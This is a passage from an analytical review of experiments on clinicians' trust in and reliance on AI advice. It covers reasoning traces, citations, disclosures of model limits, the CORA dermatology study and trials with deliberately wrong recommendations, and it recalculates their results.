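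The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, even though the ranked list led them to repeat most of the AI's mistakes. A hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors would therefore have had no reason to avoid the ranked list.

### Physicians who ranked traces

The radiologists saw no searches or calculations, but Yan and colleagues studied whether physicians prefer a trace that includes them. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases with images, mostly from medical exams and textbooks. They compared the traces of OpenAI's o3 model with and without its tools, but were not told which was which. They then ranked the final answers of both versions and of GPT-4o, an older model that gave its answer directly.

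The physicians preferred the trace with tools in 84.1 percent of cases. The figure was highest for treatment decisions (89.6 percent) and lowest for diagnoses (79.1 percent). The researchers used the physicians' notes and the record of tool calls to sort the main reasons for these preferences.

| Why they preferred the trace | Cases (of 265) | Why they did not | Cases (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cited literature or guidelines | 119 | It went in circles or overthought | 21 |
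| It pointed to the relevant part of an image | 69 | It misapplied evidence it had found | 15 |
| It corrected itself | 66 | It missed or invented findings in an image | 10 |
| It used a clinical calculator | 11 | It left a conflict between tools unresolved | 4 |

These preferences are reasonable, because a guideline search gives a physician something to check and a calculator is less likely than a language model to get the arithmetic wrong. But a trace with all four attractive features could still support a wrong answer. In the case on which the adenosine example is modeled, the agent first proposes adenosine, then withdraws the proposal because the patient has asthma. A reader may well find this reassuring, because the agent appears to have checked the patient's history. The same correction would appear, and be equally reassuring, if the agent had missed the patient's weak ventricle.

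The physicians also could not be fully blinded, since a trace that includes searches is easy to recognize. They judged the traces partly on transparency and on how well evidence supported them, which gave the version with tools an advantage.

The paper's totals show that the physicians' preference for a trace could be only a weak sign that the answer was right. Another language model, used as a judge, marked o3 with tools right in only 110 of 315 cases (34.9 percent). The physicians preferred the trace in all but 50 cases, so they must have preferred it for at least 155 of the 205 wrong answers (76 percent). Even if they also preferred it for every right answer, a preferred trace would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, which would raise the chance that the answer was right from 35 percent to 42 percent. The judge may have marked some answers incorrectly, but it would have to be wrong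 very often to change this result much.

Yan and colleagues measured over-reliance by counting the wrong answers that physicians ranked first. This happened with 49 of the 205 wrong answers from o3 with tools (23.9 percent) and 67 of the wrong answers from o3 without them (27.4 percent), so the tools made little difference. The difference was much larger for right answers, which physicians failed to rank first in 4.6 percent of cases with tools and 52.9 percent without.

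However, a forced ranking is weak evidence of reliance. If all three answers are wrong, the physician must still rank one first, and the study counts this as over-reliance even if she would never have acted on that answer. If two answers are right, she can rank only one first, and the study counts the other as a right answer that she distrusted. For example, if o3 recommends verapamil both with and without tools and she ranks the version with the guideline search first, the study counts one case of distrust even though she accepted the right drug. The sharp fall in "rejected" right answers could largely result from such cases.

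The physicians also didn't treat any patients, and they didn't commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. They only reported how willing they would be to adopt a recommendation, including whether it would change their minds if they had disagreed. The study is good evidence that physicians like to see searches and citations, but it doesn't show whether seeing them improves their decisions.

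### When the reader knows something the AI does not

In the adenosine case, the physician is most useful when she has information that the agent lacks, such as the cardiologist's remark about the weak ventricle. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) created a similar situation for 752 people without medical training, who played hiring managers and predicted which applicants a company would hire. For each applicant, they made a first decision, saw an AI's recommendation, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every right decision.

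In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI both knew the applicant's education and experience. In the next 20, the participants also knew how well the applicant's personality fitted the job, which was the most important of the three factors. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this information. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

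| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Extra information that the AI lacked | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

People sensibly agreed with the AI less often when they had information it lacked. But agreement fell less among those who saw the AI's reasoning, even though that reasoning could not have included the most important factor. The extra information raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when people saw no reasoning, 16.2 when they saw the short version and 15.0 when they saw the long one.

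Part of this difference may arise because participants who saw the reasoning had less room to improve in the second half of the experiment. Seeing it had already slightly improved their decisions in the first half, when the AI was the better judge. Their higher agreement with the AI in the second half is therefore the clearer sign of a problem. The effect was modest, about four decisions in 100, but it occurred even though the participants had already made up their own minds and knew what the AI was missing.

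The length of the reasoning had little effect on how persuasive it was. A vendor that replaced a long chain of thought with a summary would save clinicians time, but on this evidence it would not make the reasoning less persuasive.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested whether people notice when reasoning steps are wrong. They showed 68 people answers to factual questions with either sound or flawed reasoning. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer was no, but the flawed reasoning began by placing Miami in California. People accepted 94 percent of answers with sound reasoning and 86 percent of those with flawed reasoning.

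So the participants noticed some errors, or at least found the flawed reasoning less convincing, but it is less clear whether this improved their decisions. In the Miami example the answer is right despite the mistake, so anyone who rejected it because of the bad step rejected a true answer. Fok and Weld had warned of this.

A single sentence about certainty had a larger effect than the soundness of the steps. People accepted 96 percent of answers when a sentence added to the model's reasoning expressed confidence in it, and 84 percent when the sentence expressed uncertainty. The researchers wrote these sentences and added both kinds to sound and flawed reasoning alike, so they did not indicate which answers were right. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay, or only when the reader clicked a button made no significant difference.

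### Telling physicians about a model's limits

If an AI's steps persuade clinicians even when it lacks crucial information, telling them plainly what it lacks might help. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, where they asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The AI was not an LLM but a simulated model that predicted survival and side effects, and it gave no reasoning.

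The physicians received information in stages and chose a treatment at each one. First they saw the results of a clinical trial that favored one treatment, which the study called red. Then they saw the model's predictions for the individual patient. After that, they learned how well the model had performed elsewhere and whether its training data had included similar patients.

When the model predicted no survival benefit from the red treatment, most physicians switched to the blue one before they knew anything about the model's quality. In one scenario, the patient was too ill to have qualified for the trial, and 23 of the 32 physicians changed their choice after seeing the prediction. They then learned that the model had not been trained on patients like this one. Their confidence fell, but only 3 changed their choice again.

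The others were not all necessarily mistaken. The trial did not apply to this patient either, so they had no reliable evidence for either treatment, and the study did not let them postpone the decision or ask for more information. In another scenario, the same disclosure led 9 physicians to change their choice. The model's predictions for that patient were less one-sided, since it predicted more side effects with the blue treatment. A warning may have more influence when the decision is close.

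One physician found the warning about the model's missing training data reassuring, saying in a short interview afterwards, "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it." Only six physicians gave interviews, so this reaction may be unusual. But it suggests that admitting a weakness can make a system seem more trustworthy in general, when it should make the physician doubt the advice for this patient.

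For three of the patients, Hussain and colleagues also told the physicians whether the model could reproduce the trial's results on a matched group of patients. The physicians' confidence rose when this check succeeded and fell when it failed, but 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe what it had tested. They responded in the right direction to evidence they did not understand, which might not happen if the evidence were less clearly labeled as a success or failure.

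This should lower expectations for the log of opened records in the adenosine case. If the physician learns only after accepting verapamil that the agent never opened a heart ultrasound report, she may feel less sure but still order the drug. The warning would probably help more if it came before the recommendation, although Hussain and colleagues did not test a different sequence. Almost all the physicians in their study were still in training, and the screen labeled the trial "Population Level" and the model "Patient Level", which may have made the model look more relevant than it was.

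### Why the results differ

Seeing an AI's steps improved radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing its reasoning made the hiring managers use their own knowledge less. These results are largely consistent if visible reasoning mainly makes people follow an AI more often, because whether that helps depends on how good the AI is compared with the person.

For example, suppose a clinician and an AI disagree about 100 patients, and a reasoning trace persuades her to follow the AI in 10 more of these cases without helping her choose which 10. If the AI is right in 70 percent of the disagreements, she gains 7 right decisions and loses 3, a net gain of 4. If it is right in 30 percent, she has a net loss of 4. She is equally ready to be persuaded in both situations, but explanations would appear to improve decisions in one study and worsen them in the other.

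GPT-4 did better on its own than the radiologists did, so following it more often was likely to improve their accuracy. In the hiring experiment, the AI's judgment was better than the participants' in the first half and worse in the second, but showing its reasoning increased their agreement with it in both. Visible reasoning would probably also make a physician agree more with a system she uses both for common problems and for patients with unusual histories, and she would not always know when its judgment was better than hers.

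Greater compliance doesn't fully explain these results. If seeing the steps only made people more compliant, the radiologists should also have followed more wrong advice, and they apparently did not. The biased image model also did slightly less damage with explanations than without. Clinicians may resist a persuasive explanation when they have strong evidence of their own, or these studies may have included too few wrong recommendations to detect the harm.

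Some errors are also easier to see than others. Most adults know that Miami is not in California, so they can catch that mistake without effort, much as participants in the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues could see a path cross a wall. A wrong statement about a liver scan takes more work to catch, even for a radiologist.

Finally, the studies compared different things. Spitzer and colleagues compared a long explanation with a short one, but some of the diagnoses also differed between the two. Yan and colleagues compared two long traces and asked physicians which they preferred. Only the hiring experiment kept the recommendation the same, added reasoning to it, and recorded what people had decided beforehand, but its participants were not clinicians. A hospital experiment with that design would need many wrong recommendations as well as right ones. With only four wrong diagnoses for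 each radiologist who saw the steps, even a fairly large study could provide little evidence about the errors that matter most.

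## Experiments on visible sources: whether citations calibrate clinicians' trust

Citations could lead a clinician to trust good advice more than bad if she opens the cited guidelines and finds that they support good advice more often. Most experiments on citations have tested only whether people trust an answer more when it comes with sources.

### Citations and ratings of trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people recruited online each ask a chatbot ten questions on any topic. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got relevant web pages, which the software found by searching for the chatbot's answer once it was written. Others got random links taken from questions that earlier participants had asked. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

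The average trust rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations added 0.39 points, but that this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. The gain from random citations was therefore only about 0.13 points, which is small enough to be due to chance, although they conclude that even random citations raised trust.

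Other details of the experiment make their conclusion more plausible. The citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and participants saw a web address only if they hovered over a number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8 percent). Otherwise, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one, so it should have been just as reassuring. When participants did check a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people who had seen no citations. However, they didn't become more suspicious of the answers that followed.

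People who checked a citation also tended to trust the answer less, probably because their doubts led them to check. Ding and colleagues take this as support for an idea they draw from Baier, that trusting someone means monitoring them less. Yan and colleagues built a similar idea into their measure of trust, which asked physicians whether they would adopt a recommendation without extensively cross-referencing the literature. A system scores highest on this measure when physicians feel no need to look anything up, including the sources it cites.

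Clinicians might be harder to reassure than general chatbot users. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of their trust in AI recommendations about cancer treatment. Atomic fact-checking, which splits a recommendation into single claims and links each to a guideline, raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9 to 66.5 percent. More traditional ways of making the advice transparent also raised trust, but by only 0.25 to 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 for atomic fact-checking.

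This is a very large effect for a change in how a system presents its advice. But Adams and colleagues do not say in their abstract whether any of the recommendations were wrong, or report separate ratings for right and wrong ones. Several of them had worked with Vladika and colleagues on the method itself, which missed more than half of the false facts in two of its three test sets. If the clinicians in the trial saw false claims with guideline links beside them, some of the added trust would have been misplaced.

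A smaller trial compared two chatbots that did differ in accuracy. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, Carl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 urologists to assess answers that ChatGPT and UroBot gave about ten cancer cases. UroBot, which the researchers had built for urology, shows references within its answers and a preview of each source text.

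| Urologists' assessments | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 73% | 50% |
| Sources properly attributed | 74% | 30% |
| Sources verifiable | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also preferred UroBot for trust. They had good reason to, since it gave better advice and its references led to the right page of a guideline, whereas 28 percent of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or did not exist. But the trial can't separate the effect of the references from that of the better advice. According to the review *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, UroBot combined GPT-4o with retrieval. Retrieval can change an answer as well as supply its sources.

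The urologists' trust also followed the quality of the system as a whole. Such trust would help a hospital choose between two products, but a physician who already has UroBot needs to know which of its recommendations are among the 27 percent that were not correct. Verifiable sources do not guarantee that a recommendation is correct. If the percentages in the table count the same answers, at least 11 percent of UroBot's recommendations had verifiable sources but were not correct (84 + 27 − 100).

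### Why more trust is not better calibration

A trial that reports only how many recommendations clinicians trust can't show whether they trust the correct ones. Suppose clinicians see 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct, and trust 66, about the share in the atomic fact-checking trial. All 66 could be correct, in which case their trust would be a good guide to which advice to follow. But they could also have trusted 53 of the correct recommendations and 13 of the incorrect ones, about two-thirds of each, and then their trust wouldn't help distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

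The rise in trust could still be useful in the second group if the clinicians had been too suspicious before. In Lee and See's terms, their average trust would now match the system's capabilities better, but the resolution of that trust would be as poor as before.

Some evidence suggests that sources can also improve resolution. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. They also raised people's confidence more when the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, people did best if they saw sources without an explanation, perhaps because an explanation gave them a reason to believe the answer before they looked at anything else. Even so, people who saw sources agreed with wrong answers 68.2 percent of the time, so most of the over-reliance remained.

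### Physicians who read the sources before deciding

In the most informative experiment so far, physicians gave their decisions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. For this experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an LLM agent for dermatology. For each question, CORA plans a search of guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then checks whether the passages it has found are sufficient. If not, it rewrites the query and searches again, for a maximum of three rounds. A language model then answers from the ten best passages and lists those it used.

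Forty-six physicians from 21 countries answered 16 multiple-choice questions each, which gave 736 decisions. Most were experienced dermatologists, and only three were still in training. Each question had three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. She saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and judged for each passage whether it contained enough information to support CORA's answer.
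3. She kept her first answer or changed it.

The researchers told the physicians to judge the passages separately from whether they thought CORA was right. They highlighted the relevant sentences using a model that had not been given CORA's answer, and hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that a source's reputation would not influence the physicians. The researchers did not tell the physicians in advance that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

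The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues calculated two ratios defined by Schemmer and colleagues, RAIR for adopting right advice and RSR for keeping right answers. The two were almost equal, at 64.3 and 64.6 percent, but they varied greatly with how the physicians viewed the citations.

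| Physician's judgment of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept own right answer (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All disagreements with one side right | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they saw support for a wrong answer in the sources, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues call this grounding miscalibration, meaning that sources can appear to support an answer without indicating that it is correct. They suggest that an on-topic citation that does not establish the claim may be more dangerous than no citation, because the physician believes she has verified the advice.

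The dermatologists in this study read the sources every time before acting, as vendors and hospitals usually ask clinicians to do. They were still misled in most of the cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Ding and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could be misled because they hardly ever looked at the sources.

### How much a supporting citation was worth

CORA's answers were more often right when physicians judged that the citations supported them. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 questions. Chanda and colleagues counted an answer as supported if at least two of the physicians found a supporting passage, and they report that 92.9 percent of the supported answers were right, compared with 65.8 percent of the others.

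| Majority view of the citations | CORA right | CORA wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 143 | 11 | 92.9% |
| None supports the answer | 25 | 13 | 65.8% |
| All | 168 | 24 | 87.5% |

The cited sources supported 143 of CORA's 168 right answers (85 percent) and 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46 percent), a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. A supporting citation was therefore fairly weak evidence that CORA was right. Before anyone looked at the sources, the odds that CORA was right were 7 to 1. They rose to 13 to 1 when the sources supported the answer and fell to about 2 to 1 when they didn't, so the physicians learned more from a lack of support than from its presence.

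This result probably overstates what one physician can learn from a citation, because it combines three opinions. Individual physicians saw support for about 81 percent of CORA's right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones (calculated from the paper's other percentages), which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. The physicians often disagreed about single passages but agreed more on whether an answer had any support at all.

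Chanda and colleagues write that when CORA was wrong, no cited source could truly have supported its answer. That seems too strong. A guideline may correctly recommend a drug for most patients, but the advice may be wrong for a patient with an unusual feature. A physician who judges that such a passage supports the answer has read it correctly. In the adenosine case, for example, the cardiology guideline supports verapamil equally well for the man with the weak ventricle.

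Still, the citations carried some information about whether to follow CORA. Their likelihood ratio of 1.9 is better than that of most signs of quality discussed so far. For example, the physicians' preference for a trace in the study by Yan and colleagues had a ratio of at most about 1.3.

### Whether the physicians relied too much

The fall in RSR from 92.0 to 34.8 percent may reflect reasonable reliance, although Chanda and colleagues speak of "false reliance" in their title. A physician doesn't know which advice is wrong. She knows only that she disagrees with CORA and that a passage seems to support it. The first row of the reliance table adds up to 144 such disagreements, and CORA was right in 121 of them (84 percent). A physician who knew this would have changed her answer every time, which would have reduced her RSR for supported advice to zero.

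Fok and Weld's objection to judging people by outcomes therefore applies here with some force. The 15 physicians who gave up a right answer got bad results, but the same policy would have been right five times as often as it was wrong. To show that they relied too much, one has to compare their decisions with what a better policy would have achieved.

In 219 of the 736 decisions, the physician and CORA initially disagreed and one of them was right. The following results, calculated from the published counts, compare four ways of handling those disagreements.

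| Policy | Finally right | Right answers given up | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow CORA | 171 | 48 | 0 |
| Follow CORA only when a citation supports it | 146 | 23 | 50 |
| What the physicians did | 141 | 17 | 61 |
| Never follow CORA | 48 | 0 | 171 |

By this count, the physicians relied on CORA too little. They rejected correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer 17 times, and they would have been right in 30 more cases if they had always accepted its advice. Even accepting only the advice that had a supporting citation would have done worse than accepting all of it, because CORA was usually right without one too. In the 75 disagreements where the physician saw no supporting citation, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times.

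The physicians could not have known this, because they had no figures on CORA's accuracy and nobody told them after each question whether they had been right. A physician who keeps her own answer about 40 percent of the time when using an unfamiliar system is being reasonably cautious. But the result supports the view that a hospital should publish an AI system's record. With that record, the physicians could have corrected most of the errors they made by being too suspicious.

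They also did better than the citations alone can explain. They gave up their first answer in 127 of the 219 disagreements and ended up right in 141 of the 219. If they had given it up in 127 cases chosen at random, they would have been right about 119 times. If they had chosen at random only from the cases with a supporting citation, they would have been right about 134 times. They must therefore have also used some of their own knowledge of dermatology.

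That knowledge seems to have helped the physicians most when they found no support for CORA's answer. In those cases, they changed their own answer 34 percent of the time when CORA was right and 8 percent of the time when it was wrong. When they did see support, they changed it 77 percent of the time when CORA was right and 65 percent of the time when it was wrong, so whether CORA was right made little difference. The strongest reason in these results to worry about citations is that an apparently supportive source may have stopped physicians from using what they knew, even though their overall reliance on CORA was, if anything, too low.

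The physicians' reliance was not appropriate by Schemmer and colleagues' standard either, although Chanda and colleagues place it in the "appropriate" quarter of their chart. CORA alone was right in 87.5 percent of the decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. Reading the sources corrected many errors, but only when CORA was already right. In another 44 cases, the physician and CORA both began with a wrong answer, and none of those physicians ended with the right one (calculated from the published counts).

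### When some errors are worse than others

Always following CORA gives the best average score, but a hospital might still reject that policy because the exam scored all wrong answers equally, while some clinical errors do more harm than others. If an AI persuades a dermatologist that a melanoma is harmless, the patient may lose the chance of a cure, whereas wrongly ignoring its reassurance about a harmless mole leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

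Based on the table above, if giving up a right answer does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, always following CORA causes 144 units of harm, following only supported advice causes 119, and the physicians' actual decisions cause 112. The physicians' decisions cause less harm than always following CORA once giving up a right answer is about twice as harmful as rejecting right advice. If it is ten times as harmful, the safest policy would be never to follow CORA, which causes 171 units of harm compared with the physicians' 231.

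Chanda and colleagues describe giving up a right answer as the more dangerous of the two errors. Their data can't establish this, because both errors leave the physician with a wrong answer and they did not measure how harmful each answer would be. The opposite could be true in some fields, for example if physicians often miss a dangerous disease that the AI detects. There is still an ethical argument for giving extra weight to right answers that physicians give up, since those patients would have been better off without the system.

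Average accuracy can also mislead a hospital that uses the system for harder questions. The physicians adopted right advice 64.3 percent of the time and gave up right answers 35.4 percent of the time. At those rates, CORA would lower their accuracy on any set of questions where it was right in fewer than about 36 percent of disagreements (because 0.36 × 64.3 is roughly 0.64 × 35.4). In this study, it was right in 78 percent of disagreements.

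The study's questions probably favored CORA. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA classified its evidence as sufficient within three rounds, which excluded more than half of the original set. In practice, clinicians would also ask questions for which CORA finds too little evidence, probably more often about rare conditions, where they know less themselves. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a system should tell the user when its search found little. This warning would be useful if it appeared mostly with wrong answers, but someone would have to test whether it does.

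### What the study could not separate

All the physicians saw both CORA's answer and its citations, so the study cannot show that the citations improved anyone's decisions. An answer without sources might have helped as much. When the researchers tested CORA without physicians, using the same language model as in the physician study (Llama-4 Scout), retrieval raised accuracy on the exam questions by only 1.4 percentage points. A group that saw the model's answer without retrieval would therefore have received advice that was almost as good.

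Retrieval helped more with a second set of questions, based on case reports published after the models were trained. Llama 4's accuracy rose from 51.3 to 62.2 percent, and GPT-5, the strongest model tested, improved from 77.1 to 80.5 percent. So retrieval can improve advice about unfamiliar cases even if the clinician never reads the citations. That gives hospitals a reason to use it, but this benefit is separate from helping clinicians decide when to trust the advice.

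The physicians also always answered alone before seeing CORA, so some might have corrected a mistake simply because the study asked them to think again. Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but CORA was wrong in only 17 of those cases. That leaves six in which CORA agreed with the physician's right answer and the physician changed it anyway. These could be misclicks, or physicians who talked themselves out of a good answer while reading.

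A more serious problem is that the physicians decided for themselves which answers had support. A dermatologist who is sure that CORA is wrong will probably find its sources unconvincing and keep her own answer. One who is guessing may find the same sources persuasive and change her mind. The difference between 92.0 and 34.8 percent could then partly reflect how sure the physicians were at the start rather than the citations. The physicians were told to judge the passages separately from the answer, which may have reduced this problem, but people find that hard to do.

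The sample is also small, because only 48 decisions count toward RSR, and 23 of those involved a supporting citation. The true rate at which physicians keep a right answer could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53 percent with a supporting citation, and from 79 to 100 percent without one. These ranges are far enough apart that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

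Finally, the study made physicians examine every source, which few would do on a busy day. Chanda and colleagues expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question. The physician in the adenosine case has about as long for her question, but she could skip the sources, and most products would also show her the names of the guidelines and journals. It is hard to predict whether she would rely on CORA more or less than the dermatologists did. By skipping sources, she might miss a passage that contradicts the advice, or avoid a misleading one that would have changed her mind.

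### An experiment that could settle the question

Chanda and colleagues propose that researchers vary the correctness of the advice and the quality of the citations separately. Physicians would see right and wrong recommendations, each randomly assigned a source that supports it, a source that only matches its topic, a source that contradicts it, or no source. Because of this random assignment, physicians' initial confidence could no longer explain the results.

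Researchers can find sources that really support a wrong recommendation because many medical rules have exceptions. For example, a researcher could attach a sound guideline on verapamil to the case of the man with the weak ventricle. A careful reader of that guideline would find nothing wrong with the citation, so she would have to notice the problem in the patient's record. If the source only matched the topic, like the laboratory study of inhaled adenosine, reading it carefully would be enough to see that it doesn't support the claim.

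The comparison with no source matters most for the main question. If physicians give up right answers more often when wrong advice comes with a topic-matched source than when it comes with none, then irrelevant citations do harm, as Chanda and colleagues suspect. If the two rates are the same, the dermatologists in their study may simply have found support for answers they already half believed. If physicians resist wrong advice better with a topic-matched source than with one that supports the advice, then they benefit from reading it, and better sources and clearer links could make citations more useful.

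The experiment should record each physician's answer before she sees the advice, so that researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR for each condition. It should also let her choose whether to open the sources, and record which ones she opens. Another group could receive the guideline passages without an AI answer, which would show whether the dermatologists needed CORA's advice or just the passages.

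Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the CORA study. By a standard calculation, a good chance of detecting a fall in RSR from 65 to 50 percent requires about 170 decisions per condition in which the physician starts out right and the advice is wrong. In the CORA study, physicians started out right in about half of the cases where the advice was wrong. If a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, each condition would need about 1,300 decisions, and all four together would need about 325 physicians answering 16 questions each. The number would be somewhat higher because answers from the same physician tend to resemble one another. Recruiting that many seems feasible, since Adams and colleagues recruited 356 clinicians to rate how much they trusted an AI's recommendations.

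## Experiments with deliberately wrong advice, and ways to help clinicians catch it

Useful AI systems are right most of the time, so studies that rely on their naturally occurring mistakes collect very few. For example, Chanda and colleagues found that physicians often gave up right answers when wrong advice had a supporting citation, but this finding is based on only 23 decisions. Other researchers have written wrong advice themselves and mixed it with good advice. This gives them enough errors to study and lets them test whether a warning or a change of routine helps clinicians catch the errors.

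### Early evidence of too much and too little reliance

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

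AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study that tracked readers' eyes. When the AI had missed the cancer, the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent, and readers looked less closely at these cases. Wrong advice may therefore do some of its harm by changing where a clinician looks, before she starts to weigh it. Five correct steps about asthma could similarly draw the emergency physician's attention away from the patient's heart.

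The influential trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on up to six written cases and gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4. Graders scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

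The physicians could have gained about 16 points by copying the answers the model gave when it worked alone, but the researchers had carefully refined the instructions behind those answers, while the physicians wrote their own. Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived did use the model. Some may have rejected good answers, which is under-reliance, but others may never have received answers as good as the researchers got.

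Later results are somewhat better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. It also cites 2026 meta-analyses in which LLMs improved clinicians' diagnoses on average, though results varied widely and publication bias remains a serious concern.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

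*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026), a trial published in NEJM AI, tested whether wrong advice from an LLM misleads even physicians trained to use LLMs. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

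Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3 percent. The difference was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' top diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so about 30 percent of those assigned recommendations with errors may never have seen them.

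The average over all six cases also understates the effect of the errors if they affected only the three cases that contained them. In those three, the fall would be about 28 points rather than 14, from roughly 85 percent to 57 percent.

However, the trial cannot show how much of this fall was harm, because all the physicians had access to AI recommendations. A physician who receives a flawed recommendation loses the help of a good one, and may also do worse than she would have done alone. If physicians without AI would have scored 75 percent on the flawed cases, then 10 of the 28 points would be lost help and 18 would be harm. If they would have scored 57 percent, all 28 points would be lost help.

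Some harm seems likely. Physicians with ordinary resources scored about 75 percent in Goh and colleagues' trial, although the cases and the physicians were different. Jabbour and colleagues' biased model also made clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of this literature, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

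### When following wrong advice is reasonable

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads people regardless of its source. A physician given a wrong diagnosis by a senior colleague will probably also do worse. To show that physicians defer too much to machines in particular, a trial would need another group that received the same errors from a human adviser.

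They also argue that the right response to advice depends on whether the physician or the AI is more accurate, and on whether the two tend to err in the same cases. Together these conditions give four zones. In the following invented example, the more accurate of the two is right in 90 of 100 cases and the other in 70.

| More accurate | Where errors fall | Only AI right | Only physician right | Most they could get right together |
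|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Same cases | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| AI | Different cases | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Physician | Same cases | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Physician | Different cases | 10 | 30 | 100 |

If the AI is more accurate and the physician is never right when it is wrong, she should follow it. Checking would take time and could only lead her away from right answers. If they make errors in different cases, she should still usually follow the AI, but it is worth looking for the 10 cases in which she is right and the AI is wrong.

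When the physician is more accurate than the AI, and the AI is right only in cases she also gets right, its advice can only make her less accurate. If its errors are different from hers, it could correct 10 of hers, but it would be wrong in 30 of the 40 cases where they disagree. She should treat a disagreement as a reason to recheck the case, not to change her mind.

Qazi and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because they made the recommendations wrong in half the cases, whereas GPT-4 alone had outscored physicians by a wide margin in Goh and colleagues' trial. A physician who had learned from experience to follow ChatGPT would have done badly on the cases with planted errors and well on almost all others. Her deference could still cause harm, but Qazi and colleagues' trial does not show that it was a poor policy.

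The zones also have the main weakness of any average, because the physician would have to know which kind of patient she had before using the table.

### A simulation with an unassisted comparison

Researchers in Spain measured how often physicians make the same mistakes as an AI when they can't see its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 family physicians and simulated patients. In about half of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and questions the physician might ask. In the others, it produced suggestions that the physician did not see. The researchers chose difficult cases and did not plant any of the assistant's errors.

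With the assistant, physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations, compared with 62.3 percent without it (adjusted figures). The study's design favored the assistant, because physicians without it could not look anything up. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

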